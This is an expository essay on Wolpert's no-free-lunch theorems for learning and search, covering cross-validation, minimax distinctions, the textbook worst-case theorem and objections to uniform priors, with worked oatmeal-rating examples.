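These advantages are not evidence in favour of learning from data. In the abstract of the 1995 working paper, Wolpert stated that even under losses such as squared loss, any algorithm is equivalent on average to its "randomized" version, and so "still has no first principles justification in terms of average error". The randomized version is, roughly, an algorithm that makes the same guesses as often as the original but no longer matches them to the data.

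The smallest example has two kinds of oatmeal, each rated 0, 1 or 2, which gives nine targets. The eater tries one kind and predicts the rating of the other. One algorithm copies the observed rating. Another shifts it, guessing 1 after a 0, 2 after a 1, and 0 after a 2. Both make each guess equally often over the nine targets, but the shifting algorithm pairs the guesses with the wrong data. The table gives the average squared loss for both algorithms, for guessing at random, and for always guessing 1.

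| Algorithm | All nine targets | The three targets where the ratings match | The other six targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 4/3 | 0 | 2 |
| Shift | 4/3 | 2 | 1 |
| Random guess | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| Always 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Copying, shifting and guessing at random have the same average loss over the nine targets because, when the targets are weighted equally, an algorithm's average loss depends only on how often it makes each guess, not on how it responds to the data. Copying is much better than shifting if the two kinds tend to have similar ratings, but that assumption does not come from the loss function.

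So squared loss allows an a priori ranking of algorithms by how close their guesses stay to the middle of the range of possible values. But this ranking does not help show that one way of learning from examples is better than another, or explain why experience with something should make anyone a better judge of it.

### Equal averages with unequal margins

Wolpert's other comparison also applies to zero-one loss. Two algorithms that tie on average can win by different margins, as the ordinary and reversed splitting rules for decision trees did. One may win rarely but by a lot, while the other wins often but by a little.

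The earlier example had eight kinds of oatmeal, each either tasty or not. The eater tries one kind, chosen at random, and predicts the labels of the other seven. The copier predicts that all seven have the same label as the kind tried, and the reverser predicts that all seven have the opposite label. The table groups the 256 targets by how many kinds are tasty and gives each algorithm's expected OTS error.

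| Number of tasty kinds | Number of targets | Copier's error | Reverser's error | Winner and margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Copier by 1 |
| 1 or 7 | 16 | 1/4 | 3/4 | Copier by 1/2 |
| 2 or 6 | 56 | 3/7 | 4/7 | Copier by 1/7 |
| 3 or 5 | 112 | 15/28 | 13/28 | Reverser by 1/14 |
| 4 | 70 | 4/7 | 3/7 | Reverser by 1/7 |

Both algorithms have an average error of 1/2, and each one's winning margins add up to 18. But the reverser wins on 182 targets, by at most 1/7, while the copier wins on only 74, by as much as 1. The imbalance grows with the number of kinds. With 1,000 kinds, the reverser's largest margin would be 1/999, and the copier's would still be 1.

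A cautious person might choose whichever of the two has the smaller worst shortfall against the other. Statisticians call this a minimax rule, because it minimizes the maximum regret. It favours the copier, who is never more than 1/7 behind. Wolpert calls the asymmetry a head-to-head minimax distinction. In 2020 he described it as a case where some targets put algorithm A ahead of B by k, but no target puts B ahead of A by k. In the table, this holds for k = 1/2 and k = 1.

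The no-free-lunch theorems allow this because they don't determine how two algorithms' errors vary together from target to target. Wolpert listed several possibilities in 2021. Two algorithms may have equal expected errors on every target. One may beat random guessing on exactly the targets where the other does worse than random, as with the copier and the reverser. Or one may be vastly better on a few targets and slightly worse on the many others.

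### What Wolpert proved about cross-validation and what he conjectured

The oatmeal table is enough to prove that two algorithms with equal averages can still beat each other by unequal margins. Wolpert hoped that an asymmetry of this kind might explain why nearly everyone prefers cross-validation to anti-cross-validation. In the 1995 abstract he claimed only that cross-validation "may have better minimax properties", even for zero-one loss. In 2020 he still called it interesting to "speculate" that head-to-head distinctions might ultimately justify cross-validation and other common heuristics.

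One can check this directly for particular candidates, such as the two algorithms in an example from Wolpert's 2021 paper. The majority algorithm predicts, for every unseen input, whichever label was more common in the training set, and the anti-majority algorithm predicts the less common one. Suppose the eater tries two of the eight kinds. Cross-validation trains each candidate on one bowl and tests it on the other, then swaps the bowls. If the two bowls have the same label, the majority algorithm passes both tests, and if their labels differ, the anti-majority algorithm does. The winner is then trained on both bowls and predicts the remaining six kinds. When the labels differ, neither is more common, so the candidates need a rule for ties. Suppose the majority algorithm then predicts "not tasty" and the anti-majority algorithm "tasty".

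With these rules, cross-validation predicts "tasty" for the other six kinds unless both bowls were bad, and anti-cross-validation always predicts the opposite. If all eight kinds have the same label, cross-validation is always right and anti-cross-validation is always wrong, a margin of 1. Cross-validation does worst when exactly three kinds are tasty. It is then wrong 62.5 percent of the time, while anti-cross-validation is wrong 37.5 percent of the time, a margin of 1/4. So the conjecture is true for these two candidates.

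Despite its better minimax record, cross-validation can do worse than anti-cross-validation under some priors, as Wolpert proved with this pair of candidates. He started with a prior that allows only the two constant targets, "all tasty" and "none tasty", under which anti-cross-validation is always wrong. By the no-free-lunch theorem, some other prior must then make it better than a coin toss. Because the errors of the two methods always add up to 1 here, cross-validation must be worse than a coin toss under that prior. In the example above, one such prior makes the 56 targets with exactly three tasty kinds equally likely.

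Whether a head-to-head advantage is a reason to choose an algorithm depends on whether the choice is made before or after seeing the training data. Suppose the eater has already tried one bowl and found it bad. The copier now predicts that the other seven are all bad, and the reverser predicts that they are all tasty. Of the 128 remaining targets, the copier is perfect on exactly one and the reverser on exactly one other. Given this training set, for every target on which the copier wins, there is another on which the reverser wins by the same margin, as the mirror-image argument requires. The asymmetry appears only in an average over the bowls that the eater might have tried first. If seven kinds are tasty, for instance, the reverser is perfect only if the eater happens to start with the single bad kind, a one-in-eight chance.

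The asymmetry therefore doesn't matter to a Bayesian, who averages over targets and holds the data fixed. Wolpert accepted this in 2021, writing that head-to-head distinctions give no reason to prefer one algorithm to another under the most conventional formulations of Bayesian decision theory. He also suggested that such distinctions might have mattered in the evolution of life under natural selection. Someone who must choose a method before seeing any data, and who fears a large shortfall more than many small ones, could reasonably disagree with the Bayesian view.

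### Averages over hypotheses

The third comparison keeps the target fixed and averages over the algorithm's guesses, or hypotheses. The first oatmeal table, in which the eater had tried six kinds and two remained, shows the result. Each row is one guess about the two untried bowls, and each column is one possible truth. The no-free-lunch theorem averages along a row, whereas this comparison averages down a column. Every column contains the same errors as every row, 0, 1/2, 1/2 and 1, so the average is 1/2 either way. In 2020 Wolpert explained that rows and columns match whenever the loss function is symmetric, because the matrix of losses is then symmetric in target and guess.

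Averaging over hypotheses requires weaker assumptions than averaging over targets. The rows all average 1/2 when the four truths count equally, but not under most other weights. If each column averages 1/2, however, so does any weighted mixture of the columns. A result about averages over hypotheses therefore holds for every prior over targets, so the objection that real targets are not all equally likely does not apply to it. It also does not require a vertical likelihood. The friend who knew all eight kinds and always served the bad ones first changed the average over targets, but the average over guesses is the same whoever chooses the bowls, because the training set and the target are both fixed.

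Now suppose two scientists each propose a theory about all eight kinds, and a judge keeps the one that makes fewer mistakes on the six tried bowls. If all 256 possible theories are equally likely, a theory's labels for the tried bowls carry no information about its labels for the untried ones. Averaged over all pairs of theories, the judge's choice therefore has an OTS error of 1/2, and so does the choice of a judge who keeps the worse-fitting theory. This is true for every target, so it holds under any prior over targets.

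### Why no prior justifies cross-validation by itself

Wolpert concluded that cross-validation cannot be justified as a Bayesian procedure. Cross-validation chooses among algorithms, whose guesses change with the data, so the argument needs one more step.

Cross-validation tests an algorithm trained on part of the training set, then uses the same algorithm trained on the whole set. An algorithm need not behave similarly in the two cases. We can replace the majority and anti-majority algorithms with two switching algorithms. The first acts like the majority algorithm when it has seen one bowl and like the anti-majority algorithm when it has seen two, and the second does the reverse. If the eater's two bowls match, the first switching algorithm predicts correctly in both tests, but once trained on both bowls, it predicts the opposite label for all the others. Cross-validation between the switching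 algorithms therefore makes exactly the predictions that anti-cross-validation made between the original pair, and the minimax advantage also switches to the other selection method.

The general proof for two labels follows the same pattern and keeps the target and training set fixed. Every algorithm has a counterpart that behaves identically on smaller training sets but, given the full one, reverses its prediction for every unseen input. Replacing both candidates with their counterparts doesn't change their errors on held-out data, so cross-validation chooses the counterpart of the one it chose before. Its final OTS error changes from e to 1 − e. Averaged over all pairs of candidates, cross-validation therefore has an error of 1/2, and so does anti-cross-validation.

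A purely Bayesian justification of cross-validation would need a prior over targets under which it beats its reverse for every set of candidate algorithms. The proof shows that no such prior exists. Cross-validation can still work well for a given prior and a given set of candidates. For example, if the prior allows only the two constant targets, cross-validation chooses perfectly between the majority and anti-majority algorithms. The justification then depends on how the prior relates to the candidates.

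This result has a weakness, since it gives every conceivable algorithm the same weight and no practitioner would enter a turncoat in a contest. The objection is easier to act on than the corresponding one about targets, because a practitioner can inspect the algorithms and remove the turncoats. But cross-validation can still lose without them. The majority and anti-majority algorithms are both steady, and cross-validation between them loses when three kinds out of eight are tasty. By 1995, practitioners had begun to argue about how much this matters for real candidates on real data.

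### When the worse fit is the better choice

In the abstract of the working paper, Wolpert stated that anti-cross-validation is a better choice than cross-validation under "a very natural restriction" on the algorithms considered. The abstract does not define the restriction.

One restriction that certainly has this effect, though it may not be the one Wolpert meant, is that all the candidates are equally accurate overall. Suppose that each candidate is a fixed theory about the eight kinds of oatmeal, and that each is wrong about exactly two of them. The eater has tried six kinds. A theory that makes no mistakes on those six must be wrong about both untried kinds, and a theory that makes two mistakes on them must be right about both. In general, if there are n equally likely inputs, m of them are in the training set, and every candidate is wrong about K inputs in total, then a candidate with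 t mistakes on the training inputs has an OTS error of

(K − t) / (n − m).

For every target that satisfies the restriction, each additional mistake a theory makes on the training inputs lowers its error on the unseen ones. Choosing the theory with the most training mistakes is therefore never worse than choosing the one with the fewest, and it is strictly better whenever the two counts differ.

The formula also shows what a user of cross-validation has to believe. A good record on the tried bowls is a good sign only if the candidates differ in overall accuracy by enough that the record reveals more about the total K than it uses up through t. Whether they do depends on how the candidates relate to the targets found in the world. In 2020 Wolpert wrote that nobody had ever formalized such an assumption, although scientists who disagree about almost every other prior accept this one without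 debate.

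## How the theorems were named, and which theorems share the name

Wolpert credits the name "no free lunch" to the computer scientist David Haussler in the first of his 1996 papers, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald note. It comes from the American saying that there is no such thing as a free lunch, meaning that whatever looks free has a hidden price. Haussler worked in learning theory, the field whose conclusions Wolpert was questioning. Grossman and colleagues contrast their own work with a study of Haussler's that either used i.i.d. error or fixed the training inputs in advance.

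Grossman and colleagues used the phrase "no free lunch", abbreviated "nfl", in their paper of January 3, 1995, and cited a chapter by Wolpert for the theorems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald find the phrase's first appearances in print in Wolpert's publications of 1995 and 1996. It spread quickly, and in December 1995 Hicks (1995) used "NFL" as everyday shorthand in a mailing-list argument about cross-validation.

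Schaffer's term, "conservation law", describes the mathematics more exactly than "no free lunch", since it refers to a total that stays at zero. "No free lunch" doesn't specify what must be given up for good performance. Wolpert and William Macready, a colleague at the Santa Fe Institute, gave two explanations of what that is when they used the same name for a theorem about search. Their February 1995 report, *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search*, held that an algorithm performs only as well as the knowledge of the problem that someone has put into it, so good performance requires the work of acquiring that knowledge. The journal version, *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), instead held that an algorithm performs well on some problems in exchange for worse performance on all the others. It added that the name was meant to bring out the parallel with the results on supervised learning.

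### The order of publication

The dates are hard to sort out because Wolpert circulated drafts before he published. *What the No Free Lunch Theorems Really Mean* (Wolpert, 2012) dates the first theorems to his 1996 work and describes Schaffer's paper as a later popularization that used a preprint. In 2020 Wolpert added that Schaffer's popularization came soon after publication, which cannot be literally right because Schaffer's paper came out in 1994. The preprint also cannot have been working paper 95-01-003 in its final form, since that number dates from January 1995. If Wolpert's recollection of a preprint is correct, Schaffer must have seen an earlier draft.

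Wolpert's 1992 paper on fit and generalization was published first. Schaffer published his conservation law in 1994 and referred to Wolpert's work. Wolpert's more general theorems appeared in a chapter of a book he edited, *The Mathematics of Generalization*. Grossman and colleagues, who cited the chapter, dated the book to 1994, and Wolpert later dated it to 1995. The two journal papers came in 1996. Schaffer therefore seems to have been the first to publish an equality between all learning algorithms, but the idea behind it was Wolpert's.

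### The search theorem

A search algorithm looks for an input with a good value by trying inputs one at a time, and it may use earlier results to choose the next one. Suppose the eater can try three of the eight kinds to find a tasty bowl. If all 256 targets count equally, every strategy that never repeats a kind finds a tasty bowl for exactly 224 of them. Whatever the results so far, the next bowl is tasty in half of the targets that fit them, so all three bowls fail for only 256 / 8 = 32 targets. Wolpert and Macready proved the general theorem with the same count, adding one new input at a time. Over all functions from a finite set of inputs to a finite set of values, any two algorithms that have tried m different inputs obtain each possible list of values equally often, so they tie on every measure of performance that depends only on those values. Hill climbing, which moves towards higher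 values, finds high values no more easily on average than hill descending, which moves towards lower ones.

Like the learning theorem, the search theorem counts only new inputs, and Wolpert compares this with the use of off-training-set (OTS) error. But it does not need a homogeneous loss, because a search algorithm's score depends only on the values it has found, and there is no prediction to compare with the truth.

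The name began in supervised learning but soon became attached to the search theorem. One likely reason is that both search papers have "No Free Lunch" in their titles, while Wolpert's 1996 papers have "a Priori Distinctions" and Schaffer's has "Conservation Law". In his own accounts, Wolpert measures the theorems' influence by citations of the 1997 search article, which had more than 2,500 by spring 2012 and more than 10,000 by summer 2020.

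The misattributions had begun by 1997, when Goutte's *Note on Free Lunches and Cross-Validation*, an article about a dispute over learning, cited the 1995 search report as the source of the theorems. *Implications of no-free-lunch theorems* (2023), a news brief from Wolpert's own Santa Fe Institute, dates the limit on all inference algorithms, including machine learning, to 1997 and credits it jointly to Wolpert and Macready. 1Cademy's teaching page *No Free Lunch Theorem in Machine Learning*, updated in May 2026, cites the search report for the claim that no learning algorithm is best on all data. The search papers do not state the conditions that the learning theorem needs, such as off-training-set (OTS) error and a homogeneous loss.

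The search theorem has also been exaggerated. Strauss and Balasubramanian, in *No Free Lunch*, their commentary for a collection of foundational papers, write that anyone who shows an algorithm to be better on a set of tests is proving that it is worse. The algorithm is worse only on the problems outside the tests, and possibly by very little. Suppose there are 256 functions, and an algorithm beats a rival by 10 percentage points on each of ten test functions. Because the two tie over all 256, the algorithm trails by about 0.4 points on average on the other 246. With a realistic number of functions, the average loss would be far too small to measure.

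### The textbook theorem

In courses on learning theory, "the no-free-lunch theorem" usually means a different result, about worst cases. The best-known version is in *Understanding Machine Learning*, the 2014 textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David. It concerns problems with two labels, n possible inputs and zero-one loss. Take any learning algorithm that receives m examples, where m is less than half of n. Then there is a distribution over labelled inputs with two properties:

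- Some function has an error of 0 under this distribution.
- With a probability of at least 1/7 over the choice of training set, the algorithm's guess has an i.i.d. error of at least 1/8.

Some other learner therefore succeeds where this one fails. A trivial example always returns the perfect function, whatever its data. A more useful learner searches only a small family of functions that contains the perfect one, and finds it once it has enough examples.

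The proof starts from the count in the oatmeal table. Suppose the eater tries four bowls, drawn at random from the eight kinds with repeats allowed. The proof allows a sample of exactly half the number of kinds. The draws cover at most four kinds, so at least half remain untried. Averaged over all 256 targets, any algorithm is wrong on half of the untried kinds. Its average i.i.d. error is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, even if it remembers every tried bowl perfectly.

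The 256 numbers average at least 1/4, so at least one target must give the algorithm an expected error of 1/4 or more. This target, with all eight kinds equally likely, is the bad distribution. If there are more than 2m inputs, the same argument applies to any 2m of them, with the others given zero probability. *Formal Learning Theory Kernel*, an online text, gives the theorem in this form, as a lower bound of 1/4 on the expected error for the worst target.

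The textbook's constants come from turning that expected error into a probability. Let p be the probability that the error is at least 1/8. The error is never more than 1, and with probability 1 − p it is below 1/8, so its expected value is at most p + (1 − p)/8. Since the expected value is at least 1/4,

p + (1 − p)/8 ≥ 1/4, which gives p ≥ 1/7.

The threshold of 1/8 is arbitrary. With 1/10 instead, the same calculation gives a probability of at least 1/6.

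The bad distribution depends on the algorithm. If the eater remembers the tried bowls and predicts that every other kind is bad, the worst target is the one in which all eight kinds are tasty. Four random draws miss about 59 percent of the kinds on average, and the eater is wrong about every missed kind. An eater who expects every untried kind to be tasty would make no mistakes on this target, but would do just as badly if all eight kinds were bad.

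In *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, Hirata (2025) published a computer-checked proof of the textbook theorem and summarized it by saying that there is no universal learner, meaning that every learning algorithm fails on some distribution. An algorithm fails in this sense if its error is 1/8 or more on at least one in seven training sets from that distribution, so it may still have a low error on most of them.

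The bound gets stronger as the number of inputs grows. A sample of m draws covers at most m of n equally likely inputs, so the average error over all targets is at least (1 − m/n)/2. With 1,000 examples and a million inputs, this is 0.4995, so for some target the algorithm's error is close to one half even though a perfect function exists. Luc Devroye proved a forerunner in 1982, showing that any classification rule can have an arbitrarily bad probability of error at any finite sample size. When the number of inputs is infinite, no amount of data protects an algorithm against every distribution.

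Learning theorists use the textbook theorem mainly to show why a learner must restrict its family of rules. The proof needs only 2m inputs that the rules in the family can label in every possible way, rather than all functions on all inputs. So if a family has VC dimension at least 2m, no algorithm given m examples can guarantee a low error for every target in the family.

### How the three theorems differ

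| | Search theorem | Wolpert's learning theorem | Textbook theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find an input with a good value | Predict labels | Predict labels |
| Score | Any measure of the values found | OTS error with a homogeneous loss | I.i.d. error with zero-one loss |
| Weights on the possible functions | Equal | Equal, over targets or over priors | None |
| Amount of data | Any number of different inputs | Any number that leaves an input unseen | Less than half the number of inputs |
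| Conclusion | All algorithms tie on average | All algorithms tie on average | Every algorithm has a bad distribution |

The even average implies the textbook theorem, but the converse is false. An eater who remembers the labels of four tried bowls has a much lower average i.i.d. error than one who reverses them, yet each does badly on some distribution, as the textbook theorem requires. So the fact that no learner is universal does not imply that all learners are equally good, or that anti-cross-validation is as good as cross-validation.

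More data also lowers the bound in the textbook's theorem but not the average OTS error in Wolpert's. Once the eater has tried seven of the eight kinds, the bound (1 − m/n)/2 has fallen to 1/16, while Wolpert's average OTS error for the remaining kind is still 1/2. The bound reaches zero once the eater has tried all eight. An algorithm that remembers its examples will therefore eventually do well under the textbook's measure if there are few enough inputs.

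As stated, the textbook theorem guarantees only one bad distribution for each algorithm, and a practitioner might reasonably expect never to meet it. But the calculation in its proof that produced the 1/7 also works across targets, because the average expected error over them is at least 1/4. At least one target in seven, or at least 37 of the 256, must therefore give the algorithm an expected error of 1/8 or more. Whether that should worry anyone depends on how likely those targets are, which the theorem does not cover.

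The textbook theorem, however, does not assume that all targets are equally likely, an assumption that critics of Wolpert and Schaffer found hard to accept. Its proof weights targets equally only to find a bad one, and its conclusion contains no weights. The version that Sterkenburg and Grünwald prefer, that no learning algorithm working from data alone is universal, also avoids averages. The fact that real targets are not all equally likely is therefore a serious objection to the claim that all algorithms are equivalent, but not to the textbook theorem.

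## The objection that the average assumes an unlearnable world

Critics attacked the equal weighting of targets almost as soon as the results appeared. In *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?* (1995), Bharat Rao, Diana Gordon and William Spears accepted Schaffer's proof but denied that much about learning follows from it. They reduced the conservation law to a remark about one unseen case. If someone guesses that an untried bowl of oatmeal is bad, the error is 0 if it is bad and 1 if it is tasty, so the error averages 1/2 over the two possibilities. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call this remark trivial.

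Averaging evenly over the two possibilities means assuming that the next new kind is still a coin toss, however many bowls the eater has tried. Rao and colleagues called this "the definition of a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". In such a universe, all algorithms would be expected to tie, and the tie is no criticism of any of them.

### Weighting targets by their probability

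Rao and colleagues proposed a different measure, expected generalization performance, which counts each target in proportion to how often it occurs. Let G(L, f) be algorithm L's generalization performance on target f, meaning its accuracy on unseen inputs minus 1/2. Schaffer adds up G(L, f) over all targets and always gets zero. The new measure multiplies each term by the target's probability first:

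Expected generalization performance of L = Σ P(f) × G(L, f).

If all targets are equally likely, this is Schaffer's sum divided by the number of targets, so it is also zero. Otherwise it can be positive or negative. In the earlier example, an eater tries one of the eight kinds of oatmeal at random and predicts the other seven. The copier predicts that they all match the kind tried, and the reverser predicts that none do. The table gives their expected generalization performance in four possible worlds.

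| World | Copier | Reverser |
|---|---|---|
| All 256 targets are equally likely | 0 | 0 |
| One time in ten, all eight kinds share a label; otherwise all 256 targets are equally likely | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Exactly four kinds are tasty, and the 70 such targets are equally likely | −1/14 | +1/14 |
| An even number of kinds is tasty, and the 128 such targets are equally likely | 0 | 0 |

The second world differs only slightly from the first, but in it experience helps a good deal with prediction. After one bad bowl, the chance that the next kind is also bad is 55 percent, and after six bad bowls it is 89 percent. In the first world it stays at 50 percent. The difference comes from a link between the labels of different kinds, not from a general tendency towards bad oatmeal, since in both worlds each kind is as likely to be tasty as bad before the first tasting.

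The law also fails in the third world, but there the reverser benefits. If exactly four kinds are tasty and the first bowl is bad, only three of the remaining seven kinds are bad. Rao and colleagues were right that algorithms may well have non-zero expected performance, but that performance can also be worse than chance.

### Uneven worlds in which the law survives

The fourth world is far from uniform, because half of the targets never occur in it. Yet the copier and the reverser tie, as does every other pair of algorithms, as long as the eater has tried six kinds or fewer. The labels of any seven kinds behave like fair coin tosses, and only the eighth depends on the others. If the six kinds tried were all bad, the last two are equally likely to be both bad or both tasty. Guessing that both are bad gives an error of 0 or 1, while guessing that exactly one is bad always gives an error of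 1/2. Both guesses have an average error of 1/2, but the first is riskier.

Once seven kinds have been tried, the algorithms no longer perform equally. An algorithm that picks whichever label makes the number of tasty kinds even is always right, and one that picks the opposite label is always wrong.

The law requires that, whatever labels the eater has seen, both labels be equally likely for every unseen kind. If the targets have no randomness and the law must hold for training sets of every size, only the uniform distribution has this symmetry. When one kind is left untried, any target must be as likely as the target that differs from it only on that kind. Changing one label at a time can turn any target into any other, so all targets must be equally likely.

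When targets are random, Schaffer's proof also covers distributions other than the one he used, which was an even spread over all probabilities from 0 to 1. Suppose a separate coin toss for each kind decides whether it is tasty 90 percent of the time or 10 percent of the time. Each kind's probability still averages 1/2 and gives no information about the other kinds, so his proof works without change for every size of training set.

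Wolpert's 1996 paper also extends the result to non-uniform averages, and some authors have taken such extensions as an answer to the objection. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the objection applies to these averages too. Under each of them, the training data are still useless for predicting unseen cases, so the algorithms may still tie only because the assumed world is unlearnable. To answer the objection, the result would have to hold under every distribution, and it doesn't.

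Rao and colleagues saw no a priori reason to believe that the symmetries exist in our universe. They conjectured that our world has strong regularities, and thought that only time and further tests of physical theories could produce a reasonable estimate of the true distribution. This is reasonable as a view of physics, but it makes the case against the law depend on what we have learned from experience so far.

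### Boole's bag and Carnap's measure

The observation that equal probabilities make experience useless for prediction is much older than machine learning. Sterkenburg and Grünwald trace it at least to the logician George Boole, who in 1854 imagined a bag in which each ball is equally likely to be black or white. He concluded that past draws do not affect what one should expect from future ones. This is exactly true for balls that have not been drawn before. If each ball is put back after it is drawn, the same ball may come up again, so after one black ball from a bag of 100 the chance of another is 50.5 percent. I.i.d. error differs from off-training-set (OTS) error for the same reason, since it can include inputs already seen in training.

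The philosopher Rudolf Carnap reached the same conclusion in 1950, while looking for a logical measure of how strongly evidence supports a prediction. He rejected a measure that gave every complete description of the world the same weight, because using it would mean "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations of the future".

Gerhard Schurz, the philosopher who distinguished the strong and weak forms of Wolpert's theorem, calls this weighting the state-uniform prior and, in a reply to Wolpert, describes it as hostile to induction. He points out that, over infinite sequences of two possible outcomes, it gives probability 1 to sequences that no computer program could generate and in which each outcome occurs half the time in the long run. Anyone who holds this prior is therefore certain in advance that the world has no pattern a program could express.

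It isn't clear that the state-uniform prior is the even-handed choice. It gives equal weight to each of the 256 targets. A frequency-uniform prior instead gives equal weight to each possible number of tasty kinds, from zero to eight, and divides that weight equally among the targets with that number. Under this prior, after six bad bowls the next kind is bad with probability 7/8, and after one bowl the copier's average error falls to 1/3 while the reverser's rises to 2/3. Both priors are uniform, one over targets and the other over the number of tasty kinds. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report that philosophers and statisticians long ago gave up the idea that a uniform distribution is the logically neutral one.

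### Wolpert's reply

Wolpert had anticipated the objection. His 1992 argument needed only the possibility of a maximum-entropy universe. But Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that his 1996 claim, that there are no a priori distinctions between algorithms, is stronger. The possibility of such a universe implies only that there may be no distinctions.

In 1996 Wolpert defended the stronger claim against the objection that real targets are not equally likely, so the theorems do not apply to a critic's favourite algorithm. He answered that, a priori, weighting the targets unequally could just as well help the rival algorithm, and he called such objections "misguided at best". He supported this with his results about priors, which made the uniform case look typical, and left the burden of proof with the user of an algorithm.

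The first part of this reply is right, because the second and third worlds in the table are both non-uniform and opposite algorithms do better in them. Around the same time, subscribers to a machine-learning mailing list argued over whether such a choice of prior needs defending.

### The same question one level up

The appeal to all priors is much weaker. For the eater with one untried bowl, each prior over the two remaining targets is a value between 0 and 1 for p, the probability that the bowl is bad. If all values of p have equal weight, p averages 1/2 and all algorithms tie. But equal weighting needs a justification. If each value's weight is proportional to p, so that p = 0.8 counts twice as much as p = 0.4, the average is 2/3, and the guess "bad" is wrong only a third of the time.

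Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that the worry about weighting all targets equally also applies to weighting all priors equally. In fact, an average over priors is itself a prior over targets, and the equally weighted average is exactly the uniform prior. The theorem about priors therefore restates the theorem about targets, and can't serve as separate evidence that the uniform case is typical.

Wolpert also considered a critic who says that some priors are more likely than others. In his view, this only moves the dispute up a level, where the same result holds if one averages over all the ways of weighting the priors. But that average again needs equal weights, which a critic can also question. However many levels are added, each side ends up with a single set of probabilities for the targets, and adding levels gives no reason to prefer one set to another.

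Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore put the burden of proof on Wolpert, who they think should have had to justify his own distribution. In their view, critics such as Rao, Gordon and Spears made a tactical mistake by offering a better one, because they then had to justify it and had nothing to base a justification on.

Who bears the burden of proof seems to depend on the claim. Anyone who claims that all algorithms are equally good a priori, in expectation and not just by a count of cases, needs a reason for the equal weights, and Wolpert's reply doesn't give one. But whether or not the equal weights are right, predicting that a particular algorithm will do well on unseen cases requires an assumption that favours it. Later authors have mostly tried to supply such an assumption.

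### Who chooses the problems

In 2005 Christophe Giraud-Carrier and Foster Provost, who were interested in meta-learning (using earlier learning problems to learn how to handle new ones), distinguished two assumptions that people tend to treat as one. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, the weak assumption of machine learning is that the process that gives us learning problems does not make all targets equally likely. The strong assumption is that we know the resulting distribution of targets, explicitly or implicitly, at least to a useful approximation.

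*Do you believe in induction?*, a blog post on Provost's workshop talk about meta-learning and the theorem, begins by treating the theorem as an overcomplicated way to state that learning requires a bias. On that reading, the weak assumption is hardly controversial, and Wolpert himself accepted it. But it is too weak to choose an algorithm, since the world with exactly four tasty kinds satisfies it and the copier does badly in that world. The strong assumption would be enough, but it is difficult to explain how anyone comes to know the distribution, because Ebtekar and colleagues showed that experience with earlier problems is subject to the same counting argument.

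Webb (1996), in *The Law of Conservation of Generalization Performance*, gave a more practical reason to expect an uneven distribution. People construct learning tasks for use with learning programs and try to record attributes related to the label, so the tasks are not drawn at random. Few researchers would worry if their program did badly on labels produced by a random number generator, or on labels that counted missing attribute values when the program could not test whether a value was missing. A knowledgeable user would not apply machine learning to such data.

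This explains how algorithms and problems might come to suit each other without any claim about the universe as a whole, and it fits the way people assemble data sets. Wolpert's question still applies, though. A person who records a mango's colour because colour has gone with taste before is relying on an inference from past mangoes, so the assumption now lies in how the data were prepared rather than in the algorithm.

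### Thornton's argument from first principles

Wolpert had said that only a proof from first principles would justify an assumption about the distribution of problems, since any appeal to experience is itself the kind of inference in dispute. Thornton (1999), in *There is No Free Lunch but the Starter is Cheap*, tried to supply such a proof.

He first divided learning problems by what determines the answer. In a non-relational problem, the answer depends on particular values, as when every hot bowl is tasty. In a relational problem, it depends on a relationship among the values, as when the answer is 1 if the first number is greater than the second. A finite data set contains finitely many combinations of values but allows infinitely many relationships, so relational problems are much harder to search. Parity, on which Schaffer's pruned trees did badly, is the extreme example, because the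 nearest neighbours of every case have the opposite label, like adjacent squares on a chessboard.

Thornton then sorted problems into four categories: learnable non-relationally, learnable relationally, learnable by a mixture of the two, and unlearnable. A problem is unlearnable if the patterns in the training data do not carry over to the test data. He argued that, with no knowledge of the domain, we should treat the four categories as equally likely. An effective learner should then beat chance on half of all problems and do worse than chance on only a quarter of them.

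The problem is giving the four categories equal weight. This is again a uniform prior, but over categories that Thornton chose himself and that contain unequal numbers of targets. The oatmeal table shows how much the average error depends on how the targets are divided. After six bad bowls, there are four possible targets, and the guess that the last two kinds are also bad has an average error of 1/2 over them. If we instead use two categories, "the pattern continues for both kinds" and "it does not", and give each a probability of 1/2, the same guess has an average error of 1/3. Someone else could make "the pattern reverses for both kinds" a separate category and get the opposite result.

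Thornton also argued that researchers usually choose attributes that are nearly independent of one another, which he thought removes most relational effects. He guessed that perhaps 95 percent of real-world problems are non-relational by design. But a label can depend on the relationship between attributes even when the attributes are independent of one another. The five attributes in Schaffer's parity experiments were completely independent, and the problem was still perfectly relational.

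His measurements are more useful. For 16 commonly used data sets, he calculated the share of cases whose nearest neighbour has the same label, which he called geometric separability. It ranged from 62 to 100 percent and averaged 85, while for parity it is zero. The comparison with zero makes these figures look more impressive than they are, because random labels would score about 50 percent with two equally common classes, and about 90 percent if 95 percent of the cases had the same label. Even so, the figures are evidence that similar cases tend to have similar labels in these data sets, which would explain why ordinary methods do well on them. This evidence is empirical, however, and Wolpert asked for a proof from first principles.

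### Simplicity as the missing assumption

The most popular candidate for the missing assumption is that real targets tend to be simple. One version, the "Bayesian Occam's razor", compares whole models, where a model is a collection of targets with a probability for each. Suppose that in model A all eight kinds of oatmeal have the same label, tasty or bad with equal probability, and that in model B all 256 targets are equally likely. The probability that six different kinds are all bad is 1/2 under model A and 1/64 under model B. If the two models were equally credible to begin with, A is 32 times as credible as B after six bad bowls, and the next kind is bad with a probability of about 98 percent. The evidence apparently favors the simple model without any special preference for it.

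Wolpert (2020) answers that the choice of models in this reasoning is a hidden prior, and that redefining the models can make any algorithm look better than any other. The oatmeal case supports this. If we replace A with a model in which the two hot, bright kinds always have the opposite label to the other six, the new model also gives six bad bowls a probability of 1/2. It therefore also becomes 32 times as credible as B, but now the next kind is tasty with a probability of about 98 percent.

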